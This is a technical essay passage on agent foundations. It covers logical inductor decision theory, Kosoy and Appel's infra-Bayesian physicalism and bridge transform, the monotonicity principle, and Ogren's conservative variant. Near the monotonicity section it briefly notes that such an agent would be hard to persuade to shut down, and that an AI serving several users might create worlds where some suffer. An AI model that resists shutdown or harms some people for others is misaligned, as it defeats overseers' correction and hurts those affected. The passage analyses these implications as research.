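Logical inductors can do better than the proof search on World 2. Suppose that on day n, A counts the primes below 10^n, and World 2 does the same by its own method. For every n, "World 2 writes A's output" is a theorem. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches a dollar, usually long before a proof is found. If A's outputs also look random to every fast trader, with 1s and 2s equally common, the price of "A returns 2" stays near 50 cents. Assuming that A returns 2 should then make it nearly certain that World 2 writes a 2 without affecting World 3's stored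 1, which is what we want from a test of dependence.

Agents are often easy to predict, and once a logical inductor's probability for an output approaches zero, probabilities conditional on that output can become meaningless. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about what follows from a false statement until the statement is refuted, but they can't guarantee this.

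### A trader who is never proved wrong

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how an agent that uses logical probabilities can keep making the worse choice. Every day the agent takes either a five, which pays 0.5, or a ten, which pays 1, depending on which has the higher expected payoff according to a logical inductor. One trader starts with most of the money in the inductor's market and bets that taking the five will pay 0.5 and taking the ten will pay 0. The agent relies on the resulting prices and takes the five. The first bet was correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day, so the agent can go on taking the five forever.

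These prices satisfy the condition for a logical inductor, but so do others under which the agent takes the ten. To determine what depends on A, we therefore have to specify which inductor we are using, as well as A and the world program.

Sam Eisenstat replied that we can fix this example by giving proved statements probability 1, because there is a short proof that taking the ten leads to 1. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions and has to learn them from experience. Another reader suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that each action is possible. Eisenstat said this wouldn't help, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent takes the ten.

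The agent could take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. It then takes the ten almost every day, but the rule fails when the payoff also depends on a prediction. Garrabrant's example is

U = (a + 100 · p)/1000,

where a is the bill the agent takes, 5 or 10, and p is the inductor's own probability that it takes the five. An agent that predictably takes the five gets about 0.105, and one that predictably takes the ten gets about 0.01. But the inductor can't foresee the rare exceptions, so p is the same whichever bill the agent takes on those days. The agent learns that the ten always pays slightly more, and ends up with 0.01. The inductor has missed the dependence of p on the way the agent decides.

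*An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes early exploration, in which an early stage of the inductor decides when to try unusual actions, so a predictor that has reasoned for longer can foresee them. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* suggests having the agent learn from what other agents in a sequence did and what various traders predicted.

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee everything except one random bit, which the agent knows. When the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra 0.1 if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1, for an average of 0.0575. But when the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing by taking the five, so it learns to take the ten every time and gets 0.01.

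UDT solves such problems by using its prior to choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it takes the bit into account. An agent that uses a logical inductor can't do this, because the inductor's beliefs don't come from a prior that the agent could go back to. Garrabrant reports that researchers tried to construct inductors with such a prior, but that these inductors don't work for this purpose.

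## The bridge transform: reading off which computations physics runs

With logical probability, the question "what if A returned 2?" stops making sense once the probability that A returns 2 reaches zero. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, lets an agent leave A's result open without assigning probabilities to the possible results. The agent then uses the bridge transform to compare what the physical world would look like under each result. The world runs A if it would look different depending on the result.

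### Beliefs about programs and physics together

We start with a finite list of programs and a finite set of results they can return. A computational universe, written γ, assigns a result to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all these assignments. If the list contains only the prime-counting program A, there are two computational universes. A returns 1 in the correct one and 2 in the other. Adding a second program B with two possible results gives four universes, (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Programs that never stop also get a result, which is harmless because nothing in the physical world can contradict it.

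Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a state usually means a whole history of the world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe atoms and another the cells of a grid.

A hypothesis is a joint belief Θ about pairs (γ, φ) of a computational universe and a physical state. An ordinary belief would give each pair a probability. In this theory, Θ is an ultracontribution, which we can build in two steps. A contribution gives each pair a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. An ultracontribution is a set of contributions with these properties:

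- It has at least one member and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.
- It contains every mixture of its members.
- If it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution whose weights are nowhere larger.

For example, let p be the weight on "A returns 1" and q the weight on "A returns 2". A fair coin corresponds to the set of all contributions where p and q are each at most 0.5. Complete ignorance corresponds to the set where p + q is at most 1. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected loss over all members of the set, without considering any member more likely than another. If the agent loses 1 when A returns 2 and nothing otherwise, its worst expected loss is 0.5 for the coin and 1 for complete ignorance.

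Kosoy developed such beliefs for agents that can't describe their whole world, which is true of every agent inside the world. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day and has a correct hypothesis for the even days but none for the odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assume some distribution for the odd days, and if that distribution is wrong, it may also fail to learn the pattern on the even days. An ultracontribution can leave the distribution for the odd days unspecified.

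It also lets us easily assume a particular result. To work out what would happen if A returned 2, we keep only the contributions that give no weight to A returning 1.

### What the physical state settles

The theory describes what runs in a world by a set α of the computational universes that the physical state does not rule out. Suppose that A and B both return 1.

| What the world writes | Computational universes left open (α) | What runs |
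|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | Neither |
| A's result | (1, 1), (1, 2) | A |
| Both results | (1, 1) | A and B |
| Whether the results are equal | (1, 1), (2, 2) | Neither by itself |

The last row is the reason for using sets instead of a list of running programs. That world reveals a fact about the two results together without revealing either one.

The bridge transform takes a joint belief Θ about pairs (γ, φ) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (γ, α, φ). A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

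1. supp θ ⊆ el Γ × Φ
2. pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ.

Here el Γ is the set of pairs (γ, α) with γ in α, and supp θ is the set of triples with positive weight. The first condition therefore requires the actual results to be among those left open.

To check the second condition, we replace γ with s(γ) in every triple and leave α and φ unchanged, which is written (s × id)∗. We then discard every triple whose new γ isn't in its α (χ) and forget α in the rest (pr). This leaves a contribution over pairs, and Θ must contain that contribution. So if α leaves several results open, we must be able to swap one for another without reaching a combination of results and physics that the belief excludes.

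### One program with two results

Let A be the only program, and let φ be the number the world writes. "Not running" means α contains both results, so we can test the triple (1, {1, 2}, 1). Here A returns 1, the physical state leaves both results open, and the world writes 1.

First, suppose the world copies A's result, so Θ allows only the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). If s changes every result to 2, the triple becomes (2, {1, 2}, 1), which we keep because 2 is in α. Forgetting α leaves the pair (2, 1), where A returns 2 and the world writes 1. Θ excludes this pair, so the triple fails.

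If we start with (1, {1}, 1) instead, the same s gives (2, {1}, 1), which we discard because 2 isn't in α. That leaves the contribution whose weights are all zero, which every ultracontribution contains. The other choices of s also meet the condition, so this triple passes and A runs.

Next, suppose the world writes 1 whatever A returns, so Θ allows (1, 1) and (2, 1). Changing the result in (1, {1, 2}, 1) now gives (2, 1), which is allowed, so A might not be running. The triple (1, {1}, 1) also passes, so the transform doesn't establish that A is absent.

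Finally, suppose the world still writes 1 regardless, but the agent has already worked out that A returns 1. Θ then allows only (1, 1). Changing A's result to 2 gives (2, 1), which Θ excludes, so A counts as running even though nothing in the world uses its result.

| Joint belief | Pairs it allows | Can A be "not running"? |
|---|---|---|
| The world copies A's result | (1, 1), (2, 2) | No |
| The world ignores A's result | (1, 1), (2, 1) | Yes |
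| The world ignores A's result, and A certainly returns 1 | (1, 1) | No |

The third row is a new kind of false match because it comes from the agent's knowledge of arithmetic rather than from anything in the world.

An agent can't avoid it by giving each result an ordinary probability of 1/2. If the world always writes 1, this belief allows a weight of at most 1/2 on (1, 1) and at most 1/2 on (2, 1). Suppose we put a weight of 1/2 on each of (1, {1, 2}, 1) and (2, {1, 2}, 1), so that A certainly isn't running. When s changes every result to 2, the weight on (2, 1) becomes 1, but the belief allows at most 1/2 there.

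Writing out the conditions for all four functions s shows that a contribution that puts weight q on "not running" has a total weight of at most 1 − q. If the weights add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do, q must be zero. Kosoy concludes that for ordinary Bayesian beliefs, more or less every program is always running. To ask whether a world runs A, the agent has to leave A's result open.

The second condition is concise but not obviously right. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to quantum measurements, remarks that allowing every function s "doesn't feel fully principled". Γ is a table of programs and their results, and an arbitrary s can scramble the whole table, ignoring which program each result belongs to. The theorems on quantum mechanics mostly need only that, for any two γ, some s turns the first into the second, so they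 might still hold if the definition changed.

### A noisy copy

Suppose the world's response to A is partly random. If A returns 1, the world writes 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. If A returns 2, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent leaves A's result open, as before.

We can calculate how much weight "not running" can have. Consider the triples in which α contains both results and the world writes 1. If s changes every result to 1, their total weight must fit under 0.8. If s changes every result to 2, it must fit under 0.3. So it is at most 0.3. For the triples in which the world writes 2, the limits are 0.2 and 0.7, so their total is at most 0.2. Together, "not running" has a weight of at most

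min(0.8, 0.3) + min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.5.

This number is the overlap of the two distributions. Kosoy and Appel prove that the largest possible weight equals the overlap when there is one program with two possible results and the agent leaves the result open.

A world that tosses a fair coin would behave in the same way. It copies A's result on heads, and on tails it writes 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, regardless of A's result. The probability of writing 1 is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if A returns 1, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if A returns 2. The world uses A's result only on heads, so A may be absent in half of the cases.

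Identical distributions overlap completely, so the limit is 1. If the distributions have no outcome in common, the limit is 0 and A certainly runs.

### Finding the agent by its histories

To find an agent, we put its program, which Kosoy and Appel call G, on the list. G takes a history of past actions and observations and returns the next action. The list contains a separate entry for G's output on each history.

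In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers how the world would look if its program G returned "raise the left hand" on seeing the red room, and how it would look if G returned "raise the right hand". If the hypothesis gives different physical worlds in the two cases, the world runs G with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

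We can extend this to an agent that acts twice. The agent raises its left or right hand, then enters a room that is red if it raised the left hand and green if it raised the right. It then raises a hand again. The possible inputs to G are the empty history and the four combinations of a first action and a colour. With two possible outputs for each of these five inputs, Γ has 32 members.

Suppose the agent raises its left hand, sees red and raises its right hand. This physical history determines two of G's outputs, "left" on the empty history and "right" on the history "left, red". The other three outputs are undetermined, so α contains the 8 computational universes with those two outputs. G therefore runs on exactly the two histories the agent encounters, and we can read these off α without searching memory cells.

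Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this for worlds with an explicit slot for the agent's actions. They turn such a world into a joint belief by leaving G's outputs open and letting the slot determine the physical history. The transform then finds G running on the histories that occur, and each policy has the same expected loss as in the ordinary theory. This holds as long as the world can't depend on what the agent would do on histories that never occur. If a predictor simulates G on such a history, the transform also finds that run, and an agent that cares about its own experiences has to count the simulated experience too.

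The agent doesn't need a location in the world, so its hypotheses don't encode one. They also describe physics without giving special status to what happens at its sensors. An agent that predicts percepts directly needs only a few extra bits to suppose that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel of its camera goes black. In Kosoy's example, throwing a towel over the camera would then leave that agent unsure about the laws of physics. A hypothesis about quantum fields would need a long description of the camera to include the same exception.

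Two copies of G with the same history don't count twice, because α records only whether an output is settled. Kosoy considers the number of copies meaningless. Two servers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, and she asks whether the same is true of two servers side by side, or of one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. But if the world runs G on both "left, red" and "left, green", the agent has two different futures, and α records both. The two robots in the warehouse have the same code and percepts, so they settle the same outputs and don't have to decide which bay is more likely.

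### Responsibility for real memories only

Now that the agent can find the histories in which its program runs, it must decide which of its outputs to treat as its choices. In UDT, these include its outputs in simulations that give it false memories. Kosoy and Appel object that such an agent can't learn, because it can never rely on its memory and always has to consider what would follow from its output if the memory were false.

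They restrict responsibility to real memories. To evaluate a policy π, they require G to agree with π on a history h only under two conditions:

- For every earlier part g of h that was followed by an action a, every γ in α has G return a on g.
- The agent's computer has returned only correct results in h.

The first condition requires that the world has already run G at each earlier point in the history, and that G chose the action the history records. The second condition is there because the theory gives the agent a computer to experiment with, and the agent can't learn from a computer that returns false results.

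In the example with the two rooms, suppose someone also starts a simulation of G with the memory "right, red". The world now runs G on that history too. But G returned "left" at the start instead of "right", so the policy isn't responsible for what the simulation does. Nor is it responsible for a simulation that starts in the middle of a history whose earlier parts nobody ran. Sleep and anaesthesia don't interrupt a history, as long as the sequence of actions and observations continues where it stopped.

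The rule has a drawback when someone pays the agent according to what a simulation with false memories does. A UDT agent can choose its output with the payment in mind, whereas this agent treats the simulation as outside its control. Kosoy and Appel call the rule tentative. So far, they have proved that the rule depends only on what a policy does on histories possible under that policy, but they haven't proved that the agent learns. Kosoy told Filan that she expects at least some simple guarantees. For example, if a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

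The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the contributions that satisfy the rule. The loss is a function of γ and α, so an agent can care whether a computation takes place even if its result is never used, though the monotonicity principle limits which preferences it can have. The transform provides a test for whether a computation is running, which UDT left to the utility function.

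### What happens when the description changes

A test for which computations are running should give compatible answers when we describe the same world at different levels of detail. For example, a world might run A, write the result and then erase it. If φ contains only the final state, A might not count as running, because that state is the same whichever result A returned. If φ contains the whole history, the result appears in it before the erasure, so A counts as running.

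Kosoy and Appel prove that when we go from a coarse description to a finer one, the transform can rule out further possibilities but never adds any once we translate back to the coarse description. The same is true when we keep the description and make the belief more specific. They also prove that extra detail changes nothing if we can fill it in from the coarse state without knowing any program's result. For example, painting the paper that the 1 is written on doesn't cause new computations to run, even if we choose the colour at random.

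The transform is also idempotent. If we discard the physical states, treat the sets α as the new physical states, and apply the transform again, we get the same belief about computations as before. So α retains all the information the physical state contained about the results of computations.

Mixing hypotheses can destroy information. Suppose that under one hypothesis the world writes A's result, so φ = γ, and under another it writes 2 when A returns 1 and 1 when A returns 2. A runs under both, since the written number determines its result. But if we mix the hypotheses with equal weight, the world writes 1 or 2 with equal probability whatever A returns. The distribution of the written number is then the same for both of A's possible results, so the transform allows that A isn't running at all.

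The number alone doesn't reveal A's result unless we also know which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and mix afterwards:

Σ ζ(i) · Br(Θᵢ),

where ζ(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis i, and we drop φ from each term because the hypotheses describe physics in different ways. They show that this is equivalent to labelling every physical state with the hypothesis it belongs to before mixing.

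Encryption works the same way. A world that adds a random key to A's result and writes only the sum looks the same whichever result A returned. If the world's history also contains the key, the sum and key together determine the result, so A runs. It doesn't matter how hard the code is to break, so the transform handles the encrypted programs that caused trouble for embeddings.

The bridge transform also finds the guarded copy of A, which failed the intervention test because it halts if anyone tampers with it. Here, we suppose that A has a different result and require only that the history would then differ in some way, which it would even if the guard halted the world.

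The drawback of this tolerance is that A can count as running even when none of its steps take place. In the earlier example, a person gets A's number from a formula and bets on it. If the belief includes the fact that the formula agrees with A, the bet settles A's result, so A counts as running. "Running" here means that the physical state carries the result, however it was produced.

We can make the test stricter by listing A's intermediate results, such as the count of primes below 50, as separate programs. The formula need not give these results, so α can leave them open. Kosoy and Appel do something similar for an agent that cares about the Game of Life. A region of the grid's history counts as real only if it includes all the earlier cells that influence it, and α settles how each later cell follows from them. But someone has to choose which intermediate results to list, and that choice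 determines what counts as the same computation.

### The four worlds

A world program has a single history, and its code contains no γ. To apply the transform, we first need a joint belief, which includes what the world would have written if A had returned 2. The verdict depends on how we construct that belief.

| | Every result left open, history fixed | True results and history both fixed | World's dependence on A written into the belief |
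|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A may not be running | A runs | A runs |
| World 2 | A may not be running | A runs | A runs, if the belief includes that the two counts agree |
| World 3 | A may not be running | A runs | A may not be running |
| World 4 | A may not be running | A runs | A runs |

Only the third column matches intuition. In the first, we calculate the world's history and leave the results of all programs open. The history then never changes with A's result, so the transform can't detect A anywhere. In the second, we also fix the results, and every program on the list counts as running in every world.

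In World 1, we can get the third kind of belief from the code by replacing the marked call to A with γ's result for A. World 3 has no call to replace, so the 1 written there stays the same. In World 4, every program on the list runs if the belief links each run to the corresponding result in γ.

World 4 should have little effect on the agent's choices. It runs G on every history whatever the agent decides, so the expected loss is about the same for every policy, and the decision depends on the hypotheses under which the policy matters. Kosoy and Appel admit that this fails for some loss functions, but they consider those contrived.

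World 2 is the hard case because its rewritten code is a different program, B. Suppose the belief links the written number to B's result but allows every combination of results for A and B. When the world writes 1, α can contain both (1, 1) and (2, 1), so B runs but A may not. To conclude that A runs, the belief has to exclude (1, 2) and (2, 1) while still allowing (2, 2). Then (1, 1) is the only computational universe left in α, and both programs run.

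So the agent has to know that A and B agree without knowing what they return. The proof search and logical probability achieved this by limiting how far the reasoning goes. The bridge transform still needs such a limit, and it takes the result of that partial reasoning as part of its input.

### Who supplies the dependence

In the examples so far, I have put the counterfactual in by hand. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does this openly for an agent that has a memory tape and makes quantum measurements. The belief leaves the agent's policy completely open. For each policy, it gives the outcome probabilities of every possible measurement on the world, using the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for these probabilities. It leaves open how the outcomes of different measurements are correlated.

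Applying the transform to this belief gives a probability that the world doesn't run the agent on any of a given set of observation histories. This probability can be close to 1 if the set is very unlikely under the standard theory, and is close to 0 if the set is very likely. The exact numbers can differ from those of the standard theory, and the world may run the agent on several incompatible histories. However, the belief already included the world's response to the agent's policy before the transform was applied.

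Filan asks Kosoy whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. She answers that the agent starts with a prior over all kinds of joint beliefs about programs and physics, including some that link the two incorrectly or not at all, and uses evidence to narrow them down. For example, if a number appears on a screen after the agent starts a program, the agent can come to believe that the number is the program's result.

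Kosoy and Appel haven't defined this prior. Kosoy suggests replacing the programs of the universal prior with programs that can consult an oracle whose answers the agent leaves open. If the oracle's answers are the results in γ, each consultation is a visible call like the one in World 1. The prior then has separate entries for a hypothesis that consults the oracle for A's result and a hypothesis that stores a 1.

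Evidence can distinguish these two hypotheses only if they lead to different histories. For the prime-counting A, they lead to the same history, because both write a 1 once we insert the correct result. They differ only in what would happen if A returned 2, which nobody will ever observe. Evidence is more useful to an agent that acts many times. A hypothesis under which the agent's hand goes up regardless of G's output fails as soon as G returns something else. A hypothesis that stores a list of G's outputs needs a longer list with every action.

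The same problem arises at a lower level with a physical hypothesis. It may link the world's history to a program T that calculates how particles move, without mentioning G. The agent can then find itself only if it also knows how T's results depend on G's, for example that T moves the particles of the left hand upwards whenever G returns "left". This dependence is a mathematical relation between two programs, as in World 2 but on a much larger scale.

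Because the verdict depends on knowledge, it also differs between observers. Someone who has counted the primes gets "A runs" for World 3, and someone who hasn't gets "A may not be running". Kosoy and Appel consider whether this makes facts about what runs subjective. They point out that an agent who learns a fact is part of the physical world, so the world then contains that fact. If I know that there are 25 primes below 100, the state of my brain settles A's result.

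This is a reasonable answer for worlds that contain the person doing the reasoning. It doesn't help with World 3, which contains only a stored number and nobody who has counted anything. If we examine that world from outside, our knowledge isn't part of its history and shouldn't change what runs there. So I don't think the transform meets the first standard for a test, which is that A and the world program alone determine the answer. But it does give a precise answer when given a joint belief.

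### Finite, but very large

A computer can in principle calculate the transform if Γ and Φ are finite and a finite list of linear inequalities with known coefficients describes the joint belief. Each function s adds more linear inequalities on the weights of θ. Finding the largest weight that "not running" can have is then a linear programming problem, which standard methods can solve.

This is hopeless in practice because the problem is so large. Ten two-valued programs have 2^10 = 1,024 computational universes. There are 2^1024 sets of these, or about 1.8 × 10^308, and any of them could be α. The number of functions s is 1,024^1,024, or 2^10240. An agent with two actions and two possible observations that acts five times has 341 possible histories, so its own program alone gives 2^341 computational universes.

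We can often shrink the list of programs, but only if we know how they are related. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the belief already determines the results of nine programs from the result of the tenth, we can apply the transform to the tenth alone and work out the others afterwards. That leaves two computational universes and four sets.

Kosoy told Filan that whether such an agent is computable depends on the prior, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A prior over all programs makes the agent uncomputable, like AIXI. With a limited version of that prior, the agent is computable but still needs an enormous amount of computation. Efficient algorithms might exist for some much simpler classes of hypotheses, though Kosoy described her own results on this as very preliminary.

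## Whether a test can say that a computation is not running

Suppose a world writes a 1 whatever A returns, and the agent leaves A's result open. The bridge transform then allows both that A is running and that it isn't. Intuitively, A clearly isn't running in World 3. But the transform that Kosoy and Appel defined in 2021 can never rule out that a program is running, whatever the program or the world.

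### Why "A runs" always stays possible

The set α holds the computational universes that the physical history leaves open, so a smaller α means more computations run. If a triple (γ, α, φ) meets the transform's conditions, it still meets them when we replace α with a smaller set that contains γ. This is because the second condition requires us to swap γ for another universe, and with a smaller α we discard more in the swap. Less weight remains, which the joint belief always allows. We can therefore shrink α until it contains only γ, and then every program on the list runs.

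Kosoy and Appel want this because a description of physics may leave something out. World 3, for example, could have two versions. In one, the written 1 is ordinary ink. In the other, some molecules in the ink form a tiny machine that counts the primes and stores the result. If φ records only the number on the page, both versions give the same joint belief, because the number is 1 whatever A returns. The answer "A isn't running" would be wrong about the version with the machine. "A may not be running" is acceptable for both, and in the version with the machine, the agent can refine it to "A runs" after adding the molecules to its description.

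This caution makes less sense for a world program than for an agent's own universe, where a closer look could always reveal something new. The program computes the whole history, so there is no finer detail to discover, and World 3's history contains no count of primes at any scale.

### The monotonicity principle

Suppose the agent loses 1 if A runs and nothing otherwise. The belief always allows that A runs, so the worst expected loss is always 1, and the agent's dislike of A can't help it choose between plans.

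Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this. For any belief that comes out of the transform, replacing the loss for each α with the highest loss among α and all the smaller sets that still contain γ leaves the worst expected loss unchanged. The new loss never falls when α grows, so they require every loss function to have this property from the start. This requirement, the monotonicity principle, means that running fewer computations can never reduce the loss.

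Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one room to the other. Roughly speaking, the universe can run the agent's program on neither input, on red, on green, or on both. The principle requires the agent to rank neither as the worst case and both as the best. Red alone and green alone come in between, and the agent may prefer either.

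We can see what happens to an agent that hates the green room by giving it some losses that break the principle:

| What the universe runs | Loss we intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 2 | 6 |
| Green only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Each number in the last column is the highest intended loss among the cases in which at least as much runs. We wanted the agent to prefer no experience to the green room, but it is indifferent between them. We also wanted it to avoid adding a green room to a red one, but it is indifferent to that too.

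For any selfish agent that obeys the principle, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Creating a separate world that never interacts with ours can't be bad on balance, however much its inhabitants suffer.

Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents illustrates this. If a life breaks off early, they assume the worst possible continuation. If the universe runs the agent on several incompatible histories, only the one with the lowest loss counts. The number of identical copies doesn't matter, because α omits it. If one history has a loss of 2 and someone then simulates another with a loss of 9, the total loss is still 2. Kosoy and Appel remark that it would be hard to persuade such an agent to shut down.

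### Reasons to accept the principle

People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel didn't know what to make of this conflict and offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

Their preferred response is that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as a special part of the universe. We would then need a theory of agents that treat themselves as special in a world where they aren't. Kosoy later sketched an AI that treats itself as an ordinary part of physics but its user as special. Each of its hypotheses includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and the AI's loss can depend on these in any way. But the map makes the hypothesis longer, so the penalty for locating an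 agent returns, this time for the user.

They also considered that the formalism might be wrong. They mentioned an easy workaround, keeping only the members of the transform's output that leave as much open as possible, but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

Their third response concerns death. An agent has never died before, so it can't be sure what follows. A reasonable prior gives some probability to an afterlife, so death no longer ranks as the worst outcome. On this reading, someone who would rather die than suffer isn't certain that death is the end. Finally, we could accept the principle and its odd consequences.

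Kosoy also suggested, in reply to a reader, that our universe can only ever run a finite number of computations, so running a worthless one takes up room that a valuable one could have used. This explains why an agent with monotonic preferences might avoid filling the universe with suffering, but not why anyone would prefer an empty universe to one that contains only suffering, which is the problematic preference. Another idea is that we are confused when we think hell is worse than death, because only the best-off future copy of a person matters and a "dead copy" is always available.

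Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the principle would do in an AI that had learned its user's preferences. They thought the results would be close to what the user wants in all probable cases. The AI would choose wrongly between total destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a lot had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, only some of them good. An AI that serves several people could have a reason to do this. For example, it could make a world for Alice in which terrible things happen to Bob.

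A year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. The defences seem weakest on the question of which computations a world runs. They explain why an agent might have unusual preferences, but World 3 still doesn't count any primes, and a test should be able to show that.

### Hypotheses about what runs

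Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presents a version of the theory without the principle and credits all of its mathematics to Kosoy. It begins with a more direct kind of hypothesis, which leaves out the physical state. A computationalist hypothesis H is an ultracontribution over pairs (γ, α) that meets two conditions:

1. supp H ⊆ el Γ
2. χ (s × id)∗ H ⊆ H for every function s from Γ to Γ.

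These conditions resemble the bridge transform's two conditions, but here H itself must contain whatever remains after a swap. For example, if Γ has three members and H allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}) with full weight, H must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). But H can allow (1, {1}) and nothing else. In Ogren's example, a hypothesis can't make it certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes 7 × 9.

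These conditions don't require H to contain smaller sets. If A is the only program, H can consist of all ways of dividing a weight of at most 1 between the pairs (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}). Under this hypothesis, A certainly isn't running.

The second condition also rules out some combinations of running programs. Suppose that under some hypothesis, program B runs only if A returns 1, and A doesn't run. When A and B both return 1, α settles B's result but leaves A's open, so it contains both (1, 1) and (2, 1). We can change the actual universe from (1, 1) to (2, 1) without changing α. Now A returns 2 and B still runs, which contradicts the hypothesis. So if A's result decides whether B runs, A must run as well. If A has more than two possible results, though, the world might settle only whether A returns 1.

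Ogren proves that mixing computationalist hypotheses in fixed proportions, or keeping only what several of them have in common, always gives another computationalist hypothesis. According to Kosoy, the corresponding result for the second operation doesn't hold in the original theory. Ogren regards such properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

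We still need a way to get such a hypothesis from a joint belief Θ about programs and physics. The conservative bridge transform adds four steps to the original one:

1. Apply the original transform, and keep only the members that are maximal in the information order.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, replace γ with s(γ) in each of these members, discard the triples whose new γ isn't in α, and collect the results.
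3. Add all mixtures of these contributions and all limits of convergent sequences of them.
4. Add every contribution whose weights are nowhere larger than those of one already included.

The information order compares how much two contributions leave open. One contribution is above another if we can get it from the other by enlarging some of the sets α, adding weight, or both, while keeping γ and φ fixed. A maximal member therefore leaves as much open as the belief permits. The selection can break the condition on computationalist hypotheses, and the second step restores it. The last step only reduces weights, so it doesn't bring back the smaller sets that the first step removed.

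Kosoy describes the idea informally as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the joint belief contains a reason why it must.

We can apply this to the world that writes 1 whatever A returns. With A's result left open, the original transform allows four triples:

- (1, {1, 2}, 1) and (2, {1, 2}, 1), where A isn't running
- (1, {1}, 1) and (2, {2}, 1), where A is running.

It allows every way of dividing a total weight of at most 1 among them. We can move any weight on (1, {1}, 1) up to (1, {1, 2}, 1), and any weight on (2, {2}, 1) up to (2, {1, 2}, 1). The maximal members therefore put a total weight of 1 on the two triples where A isn't running. Replacing γ only moves weight between these two triples, and mixing adds nothing new. The last step adds the same contributions with less weight. The original transform therefore leaves open whether A is running, while the conservative one implies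 that A isn't.

In a world that copies A's result, the original transform allows only (1, {1}, 1) and (2, {2}, 2). We can't enlarge either set α, so A counts as running under both transforms.

The conservative transform requires even more work than the original, because we also have to find all the maximal members.

Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once we drop φ. Like the original, it is idempotent, so applying it to a computationalist hypothesis leaves that hypothesis unchanged. So every computationalist hypothesis, including those under which certain programs aren't running, is the result of applying the transform to some joint belief.

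### When learning more adds possibilities

The original transform never adds possibilities when we make the joint belief more specific, but this isn't true of the conservative one. Ogren gives a small counterexample for the conservative transform, with Γ = {1, 2} and a single physical state φ:

- If the belief allows both (1, φ) and (2, φ), the output contains only (1, {1, 2}, φ) and (2, {1, 2}, φ), so the program isn't running.
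- If the belief allows only (1, φ), the output contains only (1, {1}, φ), so the program is running.

The second belief is a narrower version of the first, but it leads to a possibility that the first had excluded.

This happens in World 3 when somebody counts the primes. Before the count, the conservative transform gives the right answer, that A isn't running. After the count, it gives the same person the opposite answer about the same world. The original transform makes the same mistake after the count, but at least it hadn't ruled out that answer beforehand.

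A short argument suggests that no cleverer definition could avoid this. Suppose that a transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and keeps the belief's weights on the results of programs. If the belief is certain that A returns 1, keeping those weights forces α to exclude 2, so A runs. Suppose also that a narrower belief never adds possibilities. Then a broader belief that allows A to return 1 with full weight must already have allowed that A runs. For such a belief, the transform can never conclude that A is absent. We must therefore give up either firm denials that a program runs or verdicts that survive new knowledge.

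The table compares the two transforms when the belief includes how each world depends on A. "Agreement" means A and World 2's rewritten code return the same number.

| World and what the agent knows | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A runs | A runs |
| World 2, agreement known | A runs | A runs |
| World 2, agreement unknown | A may not be running | A isn't running |
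| World 3, A's result unknown | A may not be running | A isn't running |
| World 3, A's result known | A runs | A runs |
| World 4 | A runs | A runs |

The third row shows the drawback of a test that can return a definite no. World 2 does count the primes, but an agent that hasn't yet proved this becomes certain that A is absent. Suppose the agent wants to avoid running A because A amounts to somebody suffering. With the original transform, its worst expected loss is the same everywhere, so this wish has no effect. With the conservative transform, it avoids World 1 but accepts World 2 until it finds the proof. We would want the agent to be careful about rewritten programs like this one.

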